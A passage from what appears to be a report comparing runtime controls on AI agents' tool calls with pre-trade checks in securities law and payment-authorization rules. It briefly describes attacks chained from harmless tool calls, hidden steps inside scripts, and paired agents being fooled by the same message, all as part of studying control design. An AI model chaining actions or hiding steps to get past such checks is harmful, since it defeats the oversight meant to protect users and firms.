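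A rule can block a harmful sequence of actions only if someone has described what makes it harmful, so the hardest sequences to stop are the ones nobody anticipated. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites a collection of attacks built from individually harmless tool calls, which succeeded more than 90% of the time. *Sapien* (2026), which presents a language for writing rules about sequences, acknowledges that even an expressive language generally can't permit only appropriate sequences. For example, it is hard to write an exact rule for whether an email faithfully summarizes a document, because that depends on meaning.

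A step can also be hidden inside a program, such as a script that appears to tidy a folder but also sends a file to an outside server. *Tether* (2026) describes a control that first runs each command in an isolated environment and applies the policy to the effects it observes there. In its developers' own test, the control blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped fewer than 5% of harmless actions. Running commands in isolation first exposes hidden steps, but someone still has to write the rule against them.

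De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues tried to detect unexpected changes without a specific rule by comparing the current mix of actions with the expected mix. In their simulation, the median warning came 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. They designed the simulation so that harmless actions shifted first, which favors the method.

### What a check can do without history

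A limit on each payment doesn't cap the total if the agent can make any number of payments. A company can cap the total by giving the agent an account with no overdraft and refilling it with €100,000 a week. The agent then can't spend more than the balance, so the company's own check doesn't need to keep a running total.

A similar shortcut is possible for confidential data. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a policy that compared only the clearance levels of the agent, the file and the recipient, ignoring what the agent had read before. This policy also stopped the attack in all five trials, but it would never let an agent cleared for top-secret files email a public brochure to a customer.

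*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested short rules that checked each tool call using only its details and the current state of the database. The rules helped the agent complete more tasks on a customer-service benchmark by preventing mistaken changes that it could not recover from.

History is most useful when a strict rule would block too much legitimate work. *Sapien* gives the example of an agent that must refund a payment but learns the recipient and the amount only by reading the account. Without history, the company must either let the agent pay anyone or forbid refunds. If the check can use history, the company can require the agent to list the past week's transactions first, then permit a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list.

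## Which rules require checks before a trade reaches the market?

Since 2011, US brokers have had to check both individual orders and running totals, whether a person or a program produces the order. Investment firms in the European Union have had similar duties since January 2018. Neither set of rules mentions AI agents, but both closely resemble execution governance. Regulators have also published detailed accounts of what happened when the checks failed.

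### The path of an order

Suppose a customer's agent decides to buy 1,200 shares in a company. It sends the order to a broker, because only an exchange's members can trade on it directly. The broker's order management system records the order. If the order is large, an algorithm may divide this "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and spread them over the day to disturb the price less. A router then sends each child order to an exchange. Once the exchange matches it with someone else's order, the customer can't simply cancel the trade.

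The broker can run a pre-trade check at any point before the order leaves its systems. The safest place is the exit from the router, because software that runs after the check could still change or multiply the order.

The exchange runs its own check when the order arrives. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires trading venues to block orders outside preset limits on price, value and size. These limits depend on the security, so the broker still has to check what its customer can afford.

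A firm can defeat an exchange's limit without meaning to. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the UK's largest banks and investment firms, describes an example from May 2018 in its *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup's London trading subsidiary. Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected the purchase because it was worth more than €20 million, so employees split it in two. Just before the closing auction ended, they sent an order for 2,000,000 shares with no price limit. The rest of the purchase missed the auction, and nobody noticed until afterward that the exchange had also rejected the matching sale. The purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. Each part of the purchase was within the limit, but buying without selling was riskier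 than the original transaction.

### The US Market Access Rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. The rule covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or alternative trading system, including those that give customers access through their own connection (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010).

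The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires these firms to have controls "reasonably designed" to do several things before an order enters the market:

- Reject any order that would take the customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital threshold set in advance.
- Reject apparent mistakes, meaning orders that are outside limits on price or size or that seem to duplicate another order.
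- Block orders that don't meet a legal requirement applying before entry, or that come from someone barred from trading that security.
- Keep people and accounts the broker hasn't approved off the systems that reach the market.

The rule lets the broker set the amounts. "Reasonably designed" also means that compliance depends on whether the broker had adequate controls, so one wrong order doesn't by itself prove a violation.

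The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control," so a customer can't substitute its own checks or raise its own credit threshold. The one exception is for a customer that is also a registered broker and knows more about whoever is ultimately trading. The first broker may assign that customer some of the checks on legal requirements by written contract, but it remains responsible and can't assign the financial checks.

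In 2014, SEC staff ruled out the exception for customers trading for their own account but allowed brokers to use risk tools from independent suppliers, according to the National Law Review. A vendor of execution governance could therefore supply the software for a check, but the broker would have to control it.

The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The *Market Access Rule* guidance from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes periodic tests of the controls as the basis for that certification.

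### The EU's algorithmic trading standards

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Its Article 15 lists specific controls:

| Control | Effect |
|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders outside a set price range |
| Maximum order value | Stops orders worth an unusually large amount |
| Maximum order volume | Stops orders for an unusually large number of shares |
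| Message limit | Caps how many orders, changes and cancellations the firm sends |
| Execution throttle | Disables the system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on |
| Risk thresholds | Block or cancel orders that could take the firm over its own risk limits |

The firm must count each order toward its limits as soon as it sends the order. It must also block orders from a trader who lacks permission for the security. As in the US, the firm sets its own limits, but Article 15 requires it to base its market and credit limits on factors such as its capital and experience.

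Article 15 allows a firm to submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the override, and a designated person must authorize it.

Firms that give clients direct electronic access to a market must apply these controls to every client's orders, separately from any checks the client runs. Only the firm may set or change the limits, which is close to the American requirement of direct and exclusive control.

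A December 2024 copy of *Article 15 Pre-trade controls on order entry* in the legal database Better Regulation lists no known changes to the article after January 3, 2018. The UK kept its own version of the regulation when it left the EU.

### One order against the limits

Suppose the agent's customer has a credit threshold of $200,000 and has already used $90,000 of it. The shares trade at $50. The broker accepts prices within 5% of that ($47.50 to $52.50) and caps each order at 20,000 shares and $500,000. The agent intends to buy 1,200 shares for no more than $50.20 each, or $60,240 in total.

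The table shows this order and four ways it could go wrong. One is a repeat that comes after the intended order, and the other three replace it.

| Order | Value | Customer's total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 shares at $50.20, as intended | $60,240 | $150,240 | Accept |
| The same order repeated | $60,240 | $210,480 | Reject: over the credit threshold |
| 60,000 shares at $50.20 | $3,012,000 | $3,102,000 | Reject: over the volume, value and credit limits |
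| 1,200 shares at $502 | $602,400 | $692,400 | Reject: outside the price collar and over the value and credit limits |
| 1,200 shares of the wrong company at $50.20 | $60,240 | $150,240 | Accept |

The repeated order shows why the EU requires firms to count orders immediately. If the broker counted only completed trades while the first order was still waiting for a seller, the customer's total would stay at $90,000 and the repeat would pass. If the credit threshold were high enough to allow both orders, only a check for duplicates would catch the repeat.

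Pre-trade limits don't prevent the purchase of the wrong company's shares, because the price, size and total are all acceptable and the broker has no record of which company the customer wanted.

### Knight Capital: a check in the wrong place

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, received 212 small orders from other brokers' retail customers. Its router turned them into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) attributes the error to a faulty software update.

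Knight had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody noticed that the eighth still had the old code. The update reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, so the setting turned Power Peg back on in the eighth server. Power Peg had originally stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares and had not retested the function. The server therefore kept sending child orders without counting completed shares.

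Knight had pre-trade checks, but they came before the router. The 212 customer orders were legitimate and could pass those checks. The router had no adequate check on what it sent out, such as a comparison of outgoing orders with incoming ones. It had a price limit, but the limit didn't apply to orders that, like these, arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

The other safeguards didn't stop the trading either:

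- The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders.
- The main risk screen showed positions only after the trades, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when volumes were high.
- An internal system sent 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
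- During the incident, employees removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg there too.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

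The rule had been in force for about a year, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In execution governance terms, Knight had pre-action authorization without complete mediation. Its system approved 212 parent orders, but nothing limited how many child orders could rely on each approval. A single-use execution grant addresses this problem.

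### Citigroup: hard blocks and soft blocks

Citigroup made a larger mistake on May 2, 2022, four years after the failed auction. A trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

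The screen made the error harder to see. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a data feed was down, and the software used −1 as the price of a unit. The trader looked at the field showing the basket's value, saw −58,000,000 and thought it was the expected $58 million sale. Other fields showed the basket's correct total value.

Citigroup's order system had two kinds of limit. A hard block stops an order, and the trader can't override it. A soft block displays a warning that the trader can dismiss. These were the limits that day:

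| Measure | Soft block | Hard block |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one order | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Number of shares in one order | Not listed | 200 million |
| One order as a share of the stock's average daily trading | 30% | None for this route |
| Value of the whole basket | $100 million | None |

Firms use both soft and hard blocks because a legitimate order can be unusually large. A soft block at $50 million prompts the trader to recheck the order, while a hard block at the same level would also stop trades the bank wants to make. But a soft block leaves the final decision with the person who may have made the mistake.

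The basket triggered 711 warnings, 65 of them for hard blocks. The software showed them all in one window, 18 lines at a time, and didn't require the trader to scroll down. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings at once. One of them should have shown the basket's total value, but it showed only that the value was unavailable because market data was missing. A fail-closed control would have stopped the basket because that value was missing.

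The hard blocks stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. The other 291, which averaged about $674 million each, got through because each was below the $2 billion limit. A final window then showed their correct total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK."

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Blocked on reaching the trading algorithm | 7 | $7 billion |
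| Suspended after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader canceled the basket, about 14 minutes after sending it. A major European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup sold much less than the full basket partly because the algorithm was spreading the sales over the whole day. If it had sent everything at once, the trader would have had much less time to notice.

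Monitoring did little to catch the mistake. It was a UK public holiday, and the team that normally watched these orders had handed over to another desk, which did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. A separate risk team sent its first email about 20 minutes after the cancellation. The trader found the mistake by checking a different risk screen, which showed a large and growing sale instead of the expected purchase.

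Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the PRA, describes the case as the PRA's first enforcement under its algorithmic trading rules.

Both regulators identified the missing hard block on the basket's total value as the main failure. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by the time of the incident. The same block in London would have stopped the whole basket, which was 111 times that limit. Citigroup added the block in London 11 days after the incident and lowered the hard block on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million.

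The PRA also criticized Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. It had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018. Citigroup already had hard blocks, soft blocks, automatic suspensions and monitoring teams, which are most of the controls a checklist would require. These controls failed because of what each limit measured and how high Citigroup had set it.

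### How the rules answer the five questions

| Question | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU Regulation 2017/589 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the effect? | Yes | Yes |
| Individual action? | Yes, with running totals | Yes, with running totals |
| Independent of the proposer? | Yes for customers' orders; less clearly for the broker's own | Yes for clients with direct access; partly for the firm's own orders |
| Refuses by default? | Partly | Partly |
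| Leaves a record? | Of controls and reviews | Of orders, and of alerts and filter changes for clients with direct access |

Both rules clearly meet the first two tests, and their running totals help catch a large order that an agent has split into small ones.

A pre-trade check is most independent when a customer proposes the order and the broker controls the check. When a firm trades for itself, as Citigroup was doing in 2022, the check is less independent because the same company proposes the order and sets the limits. The EU regulation reduces this problem by separating trading desks from risk control and requiring the risk function to verify overrides.

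The rules only partly require refusal by default. The American rule bars unapproved accounts and orders that haven't met the legal requirements for entry. But neither rule specifies what a financial check must do when it lacks the data to reach a decision, as happened with Citigroup's basket warning.

The Market Access Rule requires less detailed records than most vendors of execution governance propose. Firms must keep a written description of their controls and evidence of the annual review, but they don't have to store a reason for each accepted order. Other securities rules require firms to keep trading records, which an investigator can compare with the limits in force at the time.

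### When an agent places the order

Neither rule exempts orders from AI agents. The American rule applies to brokers with market access, regardless of who or what chose the trade. Under the EU definition, which the FCA quotes in its notice, trading is algorithmic when a computer determines details such as whether or when to place an order, the price or the number of shares, with little or no human involvement. An agent that buys shares by itself fits this definition. If the agent only recommends a purchase and a person places the order by hand, the EU regulation doesn't require the firm to test it as a trading algorithm.

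The agent's own user gets limited protection. The financial checks in the Market Access Rule exist to limit the broker's exposure, and they don't assess whether a trade is good for the customer. An agent with a $200,000 threshold could lose most of that amount through a series of poor purchases without exceeding any limit.

Some retail platforms pass their orders to another broker, as the brokers that sent orders to Knight did, and the broker that connects to the market must then check them. That broker may treat the platform as its customer and set one credit threshold for everyone using it, so it would have no reason to notice one person's agent behaving strangely.

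Tang and colleagues describe "signal hardening," in which an agent turns a weak indication, such as a recent rise in a share's price, into a firm instruction to buy. Limits on price and size would not catch this failure. A control like their SAGE-Fin could supplement the broker's limits, especially if it had a trustworthy record of what the customer asked for, but it doesn't test whether a strategy will make money.

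The EU's testing rules may be harder to apply to agents than its order limits. Before a firm deploys a trading algorithm or makes a substantial update, it must use methods that ensure the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner," and a designated person must authorize the release. This testing standard is demanding for a language model that chooses its own steps. If the supplier changes the model, the firm must decide whether the change is a substantial update. Han's lending experiment suggests that even a routine change can alter decisions. The firm remains fully responsible when it buys the software from someone else.

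Other parts of the regulation suit agents. A firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately and to identify the algorithm and the trader or client responsible for each one. The execution throttle would stop an agent stuck in a loop if the firm set the limit on repetitions low enough.

In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) uses a theoretical framework to forecast "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents mostly assisting people or executing trades within tight constraints. Some retail platforms have already gone further. Foster and Sherman (2026), two members of the US House of Representatives, wrote to the SEC's chairman on June 23 that brokerage platforms had begun letting customers' agents trade for them. The representatives accepted that agents might help investors make faster and better-informed decisions, but raised concerns about investor protection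 and market integrity.

Eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee signed the letter. They asked what oversight and guidance the SEC had in place, and whether existing securities laws were sufficient or Congress needed to act, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026). Their questions don't change any broker's duties. The case for applying the Market Access Rule to agents' orders rests on the rule's text, which is clear about the broker's checks.

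It is less clear who is responsible for the agent's choices. FINRA's guidance lists a rule that requires brokerage employees to register if they design or significantly modify algorithmic trading strategies. But when a customer gives a general instruction to an outside developer's agent, and the agent works out the strategy itself, there may be no such employee to register.

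## Which rules require authorization before money moves?

A broker checks an order mainly to limit its own losses. A bank must verify that a payment instruction came from its customer, because otherwise it may have to refund the money. European law specifies in some detail how banks must do this, while American law on business transfers mostly determines who bears the loss when the check fails.

### Consent, authentication and settlement

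In an ordinary bank transfer, the payer first consents to send a certain sum to a certain account. The bank then authenticates the payer by verifying their identity. Finally, the banks settle the payment by moving money between their own accounts, often at a central bank.

Authentication doesn't prove consent. A thief with a stolen password and phone can pass the bank's checks although the customer never agreed to the payment. The European Union's current payment services directive, PSD2, therefore provides that a bank's record of a payment doesn't necessarily prove that the customer authorized it. When a thief's email tricks an office manager into paying the wrong account, the consent and the authentication are both real.

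Settlement is final once the law no longer allows anyone in the payment system to undo it. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) see this as a strong reason to be able to stop an agent's payment in advance. A thief still has no right to the money after settlement, and the company can sue to recover it, but the account is often empty by then. Mistakes are easier to correct with card payments, because card networks let customers dispute a charge. They are hardest to correct with instant euro transfers, which must arrive within ten seconds.

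### A code for one payment

PSD2 requires payment providers to use strong customer authentication when a payer initiates an electronic payment. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, explains that for remote payments, such as those made online, the authentication must also be specific to one amount and one payee. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) sets out the details, and its authentication rules took effect in September 2019.

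Strong authentication requires at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the payer knows, such as a password; something the payer has, such as a phone; and something the payer is, such as a fingerprint. Each piece of evidence must remain reliable even if a thief obtains another. Successful authentication produces a code that the bank accepts only once. The payer may never see this code, because a banking app can create it as a digital signature.

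Article 5 of the regulation adds what lawyers call dynamic linking:

- The payer must see the amount and the payee.
- The code must be specific to both.
- The bank must accept the code only for the amount and payee the payer agreed to.
- Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

Suppose the office manager approves a €48,000 payment to the supplier's real account, 2210, and malicious software then changes the recipient to 7731. The code no longer matches the payment, so the bank must refuse it. But if the manager copied 7731 from the thief's email before approving, the code is valid for the payment to the thief.

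The code closely resembles an execution grant, the short-lived permission that Wu and colleagues propose for agents' actions:

| | Dynamic linking code | Execution grant in EBL-Core |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to | Amount and payee | Every detail of the action, including the invoice |
| Issued after | The payer proves their identity | The action satisfies a policy, based on stated evidence |
| Number of uses | One | One |
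| Becomes void if | The amount or payee changes | The action, policy, evidence or circumstances change, or time runs out |

A grant therefore covers more, but European banks were tying single-use permissions to individual payments years before vendors proposed the idea for AI agents.

The link is looser when a company approves many payments together. One code can cover the whole batch, provided it is specific to the total and to the listed payees. A batch file might contain thousands of account numbers, according to a question submitted to the EBA. The batch rule doesn't mention the amount for each payee. If a batch pays €48,000 to one supplier and €2,000 to another, swapping the amounts changes neither the total nor the list, so a code tied only to those wouldn't catch the swap. The bank might still catch it through its separate duty to protect payment data during authentication.

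### When a bank can skip the code

The regulation lets providers leave out strong authentication in several situations. The main ones are:

| Exemption | Condition |
|---|---|
| Trusted payees | The payer has already put the payee on a list, using strong authentication |
| Recurring payments | The amount and payee stay the same, and the payer used strong authentication to start the series |
| Small remote payments | At most €30 each, with a limit of €100 or five payments since the last strong authentication |
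| Contactless payments in shops | At most €50 each, with a limit of €150 or five payments since the last strong authentication |
| Low-risk remote payments | The provider's fraud rate and the amount are below set limits, and a real-time analysis finds nothing abnormal |
| Corporate payment systems | The authorities are satisfied that the system is at least as secure |

The exemption for trusted payees works much like a rule against paying unverified accounts. If account 2210 is on the company's list, the bank may let an agent pay it without a code. Adding account 7731 would require strong authentication, so a person would probably have to approve it. But the exemption sets no maximum amount, and nobody has to verify that a listed account belongs to the right supplier.

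The limits on small payments restrict an agent that buys many cheap services. If the agent pays €2 for each data query, a provider that applies the €100 limit could let 51 payments through, because the limit counts only earlier payments. A provider that applies the five-payment limit could let six through. After that, the payer has to authenticate again or the provider has to rely on another exemption.

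The corporate exemption matters most for supplier invoices. Many companies send payments directly from their accounting software to the bank. If the authorities have accepted that system's security, the law might not require a person to approve each payment, leaving the company to decide whether someone should.

Providers must still monitor payments for fraud, taking into account the amount, known fraud scenarios and signs of malicious software. If they find something abnormal, they can't use the low-risk exemption and must require strong authentication. This stops an impostor but does little to protect a payer tricked by a thief, because that payer will pass the authentication. Banks can also hold suspicious payments under other rules and their own terms.

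### Checking the name on the account

A newer European rule addresses payments to the wrong account. Since October 9, 2025, payment providers in the euro area have had to offer a check that the payee's name matches the account on euro transfers, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Providers elsewhere in the EU have until July 9, 2027. If the agent enters the supplier's name with account 7731, the check should report a mismatch.

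The payer can go ahead despite the warning, so the check is a soft block, like the ones the Citigroup trader dismissed. Businesses can also opt out of it when they submit payments in bulk. If an agent's harness passes the warning to the model as just another tool result, the agent may pay anyway. A company could prevent this by adding a rule to its own controls that blocks any payment without a match. A careful thief might still get around the rule by claiming that the supplier now collects its invoices through another company and giving that company's name.

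The EU is replacing PSD2 with a third directive, PSD3, and a Payment Services Regulation (PSR), which will apply directly in every member state. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its positions on October 29, 2026. The European Parliament's economic committee then backed the PSR by 45 votes to two, and the full Parliament is provisionally due to vote on December 14. The Paypers expects most of the new payment rules to apply from late 2028 or early 2029. The name check will extend to all credit transfers about six months later.

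PYMNTS reports that the PSR will require providers to offer spending limits and ways to block payments. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* describes stronger real-time monitoring and a link between a failure to monitor and the customer's refund. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) explains that consumers will also have a right to a refund when a fraudster impersonates their payment provider, unless the consumer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. That right would not cover the €48,000 invoice, because the payer is a company and the thief impersonated a supplier.

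### Who bears the loss in the United States

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every US state has adopted, governs most bank transfers between businesses. It lets the bank and its customer choose the form of authentication. They have a reason to agree on one, because who bears the loss from an unauthorized transfer depends on what they agreed.

If the customer authorized the payment, the customer bears it. If it didn't, section 4A-202 still treats the payment as the customer's when three conditions hold:

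1. The bank and the customer had agreed on a security procedure for verifying payment orders.
2. The procedure was a commercially reasonable protection against unauthorized orders.
3. The bank acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any written limits the customer had set.

If the bank can't establish this, it must generally refund the payment. Even if it can, section 4A-203 lets the customer recover the money by proving that the thief did not get in through the customer's own staff, systems or information it controlled. That is difficult when the thief stole a password from an employee's computer.

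The judge decides whether a procedure is commercially reasonable, considering the customer's wishes, its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks and customers use. Two federal appeals courts reached different results on different facts. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves sent about $588,000 from a builder's account over several days. The bank's software flagged the payments as unusually risky, but nobody at the bank acted on the warnings or told the customer. The court held that the bank's procedure was not commercially reasonable.

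In *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), a thief used a Choice Escrow employee's credentials to send $440,000 to Cyprus. The bank had offered to require a second person's approval for every transfer, but Choice Escrow had declined in writing. The court ruled that Choice Escrow had to bear the loss.

Article 4A is also less strict than European law about matching names to accounts. If the name and account number in an order don't match, the recipient's bank may generally rely on the number alone, unless it knows about the mismatch. An order that names the supplier but gives the thief's account number could therefore go through without a warning.

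### When does a payment need two people?

Choice Escrow declined a procedure called dual approval, also known as dual control or the four-eyes principle. One person enters a payment and another approves it, preferably from a different device. A thief who steals one employee's password can enter a payment but not send it.

Banks use dual approval so widely that it can look like a general legal requirement, but its status depends on whose money is moving:

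| Payments | Status of the second person |
|---|---|
| US federal agencies | Law: an official may pay only after the agency's head or an authorized employee certifies the voucher |
| EU institutions' own budget | Law: the officer who authorizes spending can't also be the accounting officer who makes the payment |
| A bank's internal operations | Supervisory expectation: the Basel Committee's 1998 principles call for separating conflicting duties |
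| US business customers paying online | Supervisory guidance: regulators listed dual approval in 2011 as one possible control among several |
| Most other companies | Custom, internal policy or a contract with the bank |

Neither the EU nor the US appears to have a general rule requiring two people to approve an ordinary company's payments. But a company can give its own policy legal force. Under Article 4A, if a company instructs its US bank in writing to accept only payments that two people have approved, and the bank accepts an unauthorized payment with one approval, the bank will usually have trouble making the company bear the loss.

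An agent can enter a payment and an employee can approve it. Using agents for both roles offers less protection, especially if they run on the same model. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that agents often fail together, so a message that fools the agent entering the payment may well fool the one approving it.

### The IMF note's three layers

Most of these rules assume a person decides on each payment. Davidovic and Tourpe examine what happens when a customer instead gives an agent a goal, such as buying the latest book on a subject at the best price as soon as it is available. The agent then chooses the seller, the time and the amount. Their note expresses their own views, not the IMF's official position.

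They divide such a payment into three layers:

| Layer | What happens there | Supplier's invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and orchestration | An agent interprets the goal and prepares an instruction | The agent reads the invoice and proposes a payment |
| Control and authorization | Fixed rules accept the instruction, reject it or send it back | Software checks the limit, the account and the agent's authority |
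| Settlement | The payment system executes the instruction without reinterpreting it | The bank transfers the money |

The AI model's unpredictable reasoning stays in the first layer. The second layer may use a fraud score from a machine-learning model, but fixed rules must make the decision. Davidovic and Tourpe add that making a model's output less random doesn't guarantee that the same facts always produce the same decision. Their design is essentially execution governance applied to payments, and neither of them has such a product to sell. However, they only argue for the design and don't test it.

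The layers are harder to separate in practice than in the table. The note places one shopping standard in the first two layers and some payment tools in the last two. It also recommends human approval for high-risk or high-value payments, though it acknowledges that the delay can leave a bank or business short of cash. The Financial Stability Board's proposal to limit agents' access to payment systems follows similar reasoning.

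### Signed mandates

Davidovic and Tourpe describe the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) as the core mechanism of the second layer. Google published its first specification, version 0.1, in September 2025 with the support of payment and technology companies. Its central idea is the mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the user has authorized. The specification defines three kinds:

| Mandate | What it contains | When it is used |
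|---|---|---|
| Cart mandate | The exact items, price, merchant and payment method | The user is present and approves the purchase |
| Intent mandate | Conditions such as the type of product, permitted payment methods and an expiry time | The user authorizes the agent to buy later |
| Payment mandate | Notice that an agent was involved and whether the user was present | The card network and the card's issuer assess the payment |

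When the user is present, the agent finds a product and asks the merchant for a cart. The merchant signs the cart, which commits the merchant to that offer. The user reviews the cart on a trusted screen and signs it with a key stored on their device. If the agent or anyone else changes the price afterward, the signature no longer matches. This signed cart, called a cart mandate, serves much the same purpose as dynamic linking and also records what the user is buying.

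An intent mandate is closer to a standing permission. It includes the agent's restatement of the request in plain language, so the user can correct a misunderstanding before signing. If the user signs a request for "comfortable running shoes under €150," software can check the price and the expiry time, but a person or model still has to decide whether the shoes are comfortable. Davidovic and Tourpe write that mandates ensure that authorization reflects the user's explicit consent rather than a model's inference, which is true of a cart mandate but only partly true of an intent mandate.

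The first version focused on card payments made with the user present and left bank transfers for later. Extending it to bank transfers would not by itself stop the invoice fraud, because a mandate to pay suppliers' invoices of up to €50,000 covers a payment to account 7731 unless it also lists the permitted accounts. The signatures would give a court or a card network good evidence of what the company authorized, but a protocol can't determine who must bear the loss.

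### What the law leaves open

PSD2 already allows a payer to consent to a series of payments, as people do when they set up a direct debit. It is unclear how specific the consent must be when an agent chooses the payee and the amount. The explanatory text of the European Commission's regulation mentions standing mandates for services that read account information, but for services that initiate payments it mentions consent to each payment. This suggests that each payment an agent initiates may need its own consent, but the text is not binding.

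Under PSD2, customers may be entitled to a refund if a merchant initiates a payment, they never agreed to an exact amount, and the charge is higher than they could reasonably expect. Agents usually initiate payments on the payer's side, where this remedy doesn't apply. A customer may therefore have less protection when their agent pays a surprisingly high price than when a merchant, such as a gym, overcharges them.

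European rules also require providers to ensure that only the customer is associated with the customer's security credentials. A customer who gives an agent both a password and access to the phone that receives the codes has weakened the separation between the password and the codes. If a thief then takes over the agent, the bank might argue that the customer was grossly negligent. Davidovic and Tourpe note that existing regulations make it hard to distinguish unauthorized use from a user's negligence when an agent invents a detail and sends money to the wrong place.

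US consumer law also has a gap where AI agents are concerned. Under the Federal Reserve's original Regulation E, now administered by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organization, and an AI agent is neither. It is unclear whether a court would treat an agent's mistakes as the consumer's, as those of the company that runs it, or as something the rule's drafters didn't anticipate.

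The rules are clearer and less favorable for an American business. If the company gave its agent authority to send payment orders, the bank can argue that the €48,000 payment was authorized, even though the agent was deceived. If the agent exceeded a limit that only the company knew about, the bank can still rely on the agreed security procedure. The limit binds the bank only if the company has told the bank about it in writing.

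Even when the bank is not liable, the company might have a claim against the agent's developer. Davidovic and Tourpe consider product liability poorly suited to systems whose behavior can change after release. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, adds that an agent may rely on a model, a data provider and other agents from different companies. The dispute may then be about which step exceeded the customer's mandate, rather than whether the customer authorized the payment.

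### Authority to pay and reasons to pay

The five comparison questions give these answers:

| Question | EU strong authentication | EU name check | US Article 4A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the effect? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the parties agree on a procedure |
| Individual action? | Yes, except for batches and exemptions | Yes, except where a business opts out for bulk payments | Usually each payment order |
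| Independent of the proposer? | The bank verifies the code, but the payer approves the payment | Yes | The bank applies the procedure |
| Refuses by default? | Yes, unless an exemption applies | No, the payer can continue | Depends on the procedure |
| Leaves a record? | Yes, payments must be traceable at every stage | Partly, through the same duty | Not prescribed, but the bank needs proof that it complied |

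Strong authentication with dynamic linking comes closest to execution governance, because the bank must refuse a payment whose details don't match the authentication code. This check is independent of the agent when a person holds the credentials and approves each payment the agent proposes. If the agent can produce the code itself, the bank's check confirms only that the payment matches what the agent approved.

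These rules generally don't require a check on whether a payment is sensible. A bank doesn't compare the invoice with a delivery note or ask why the company needs 400 boxes of paper. This makes sense because most customers would not want their bank to judge their purchases, and the bank rarely has the facts to do so. A company that wants such a check has to run it before the instruction reaches the bank.

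Fraud monitoring is a partial exception, because it checks whether a payment is unusual for that customer. It may work less well for agents, because typing speed, location and time of day reveal little about an agent that runs on a server all night. Davidovic and Tourpe write that fraud models based on human habits become ineffective when agents initiate the payments. This probably overstates the problem, since a payment of €48,000 to an account the company has never used is unusual whether a person or an agent sends it.

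## Which safety-critical rules require permission before an action?

Safety regulators required permission before certain dangerous actions long before AI agents existed. Unlike a mistaken payment, which a court can order someone to return, a train collision can't be reversed. A machine can grant permission on railroads and in drone traffic, while an authorized person grants it for confined spaces, nuclear reactors and controlled drugs. Machines do well when the decision depends on something sensors can detect, such as whether a stretch of track is empty, but whether a patient needs morphine is harder to measure.

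### Railway interlocking

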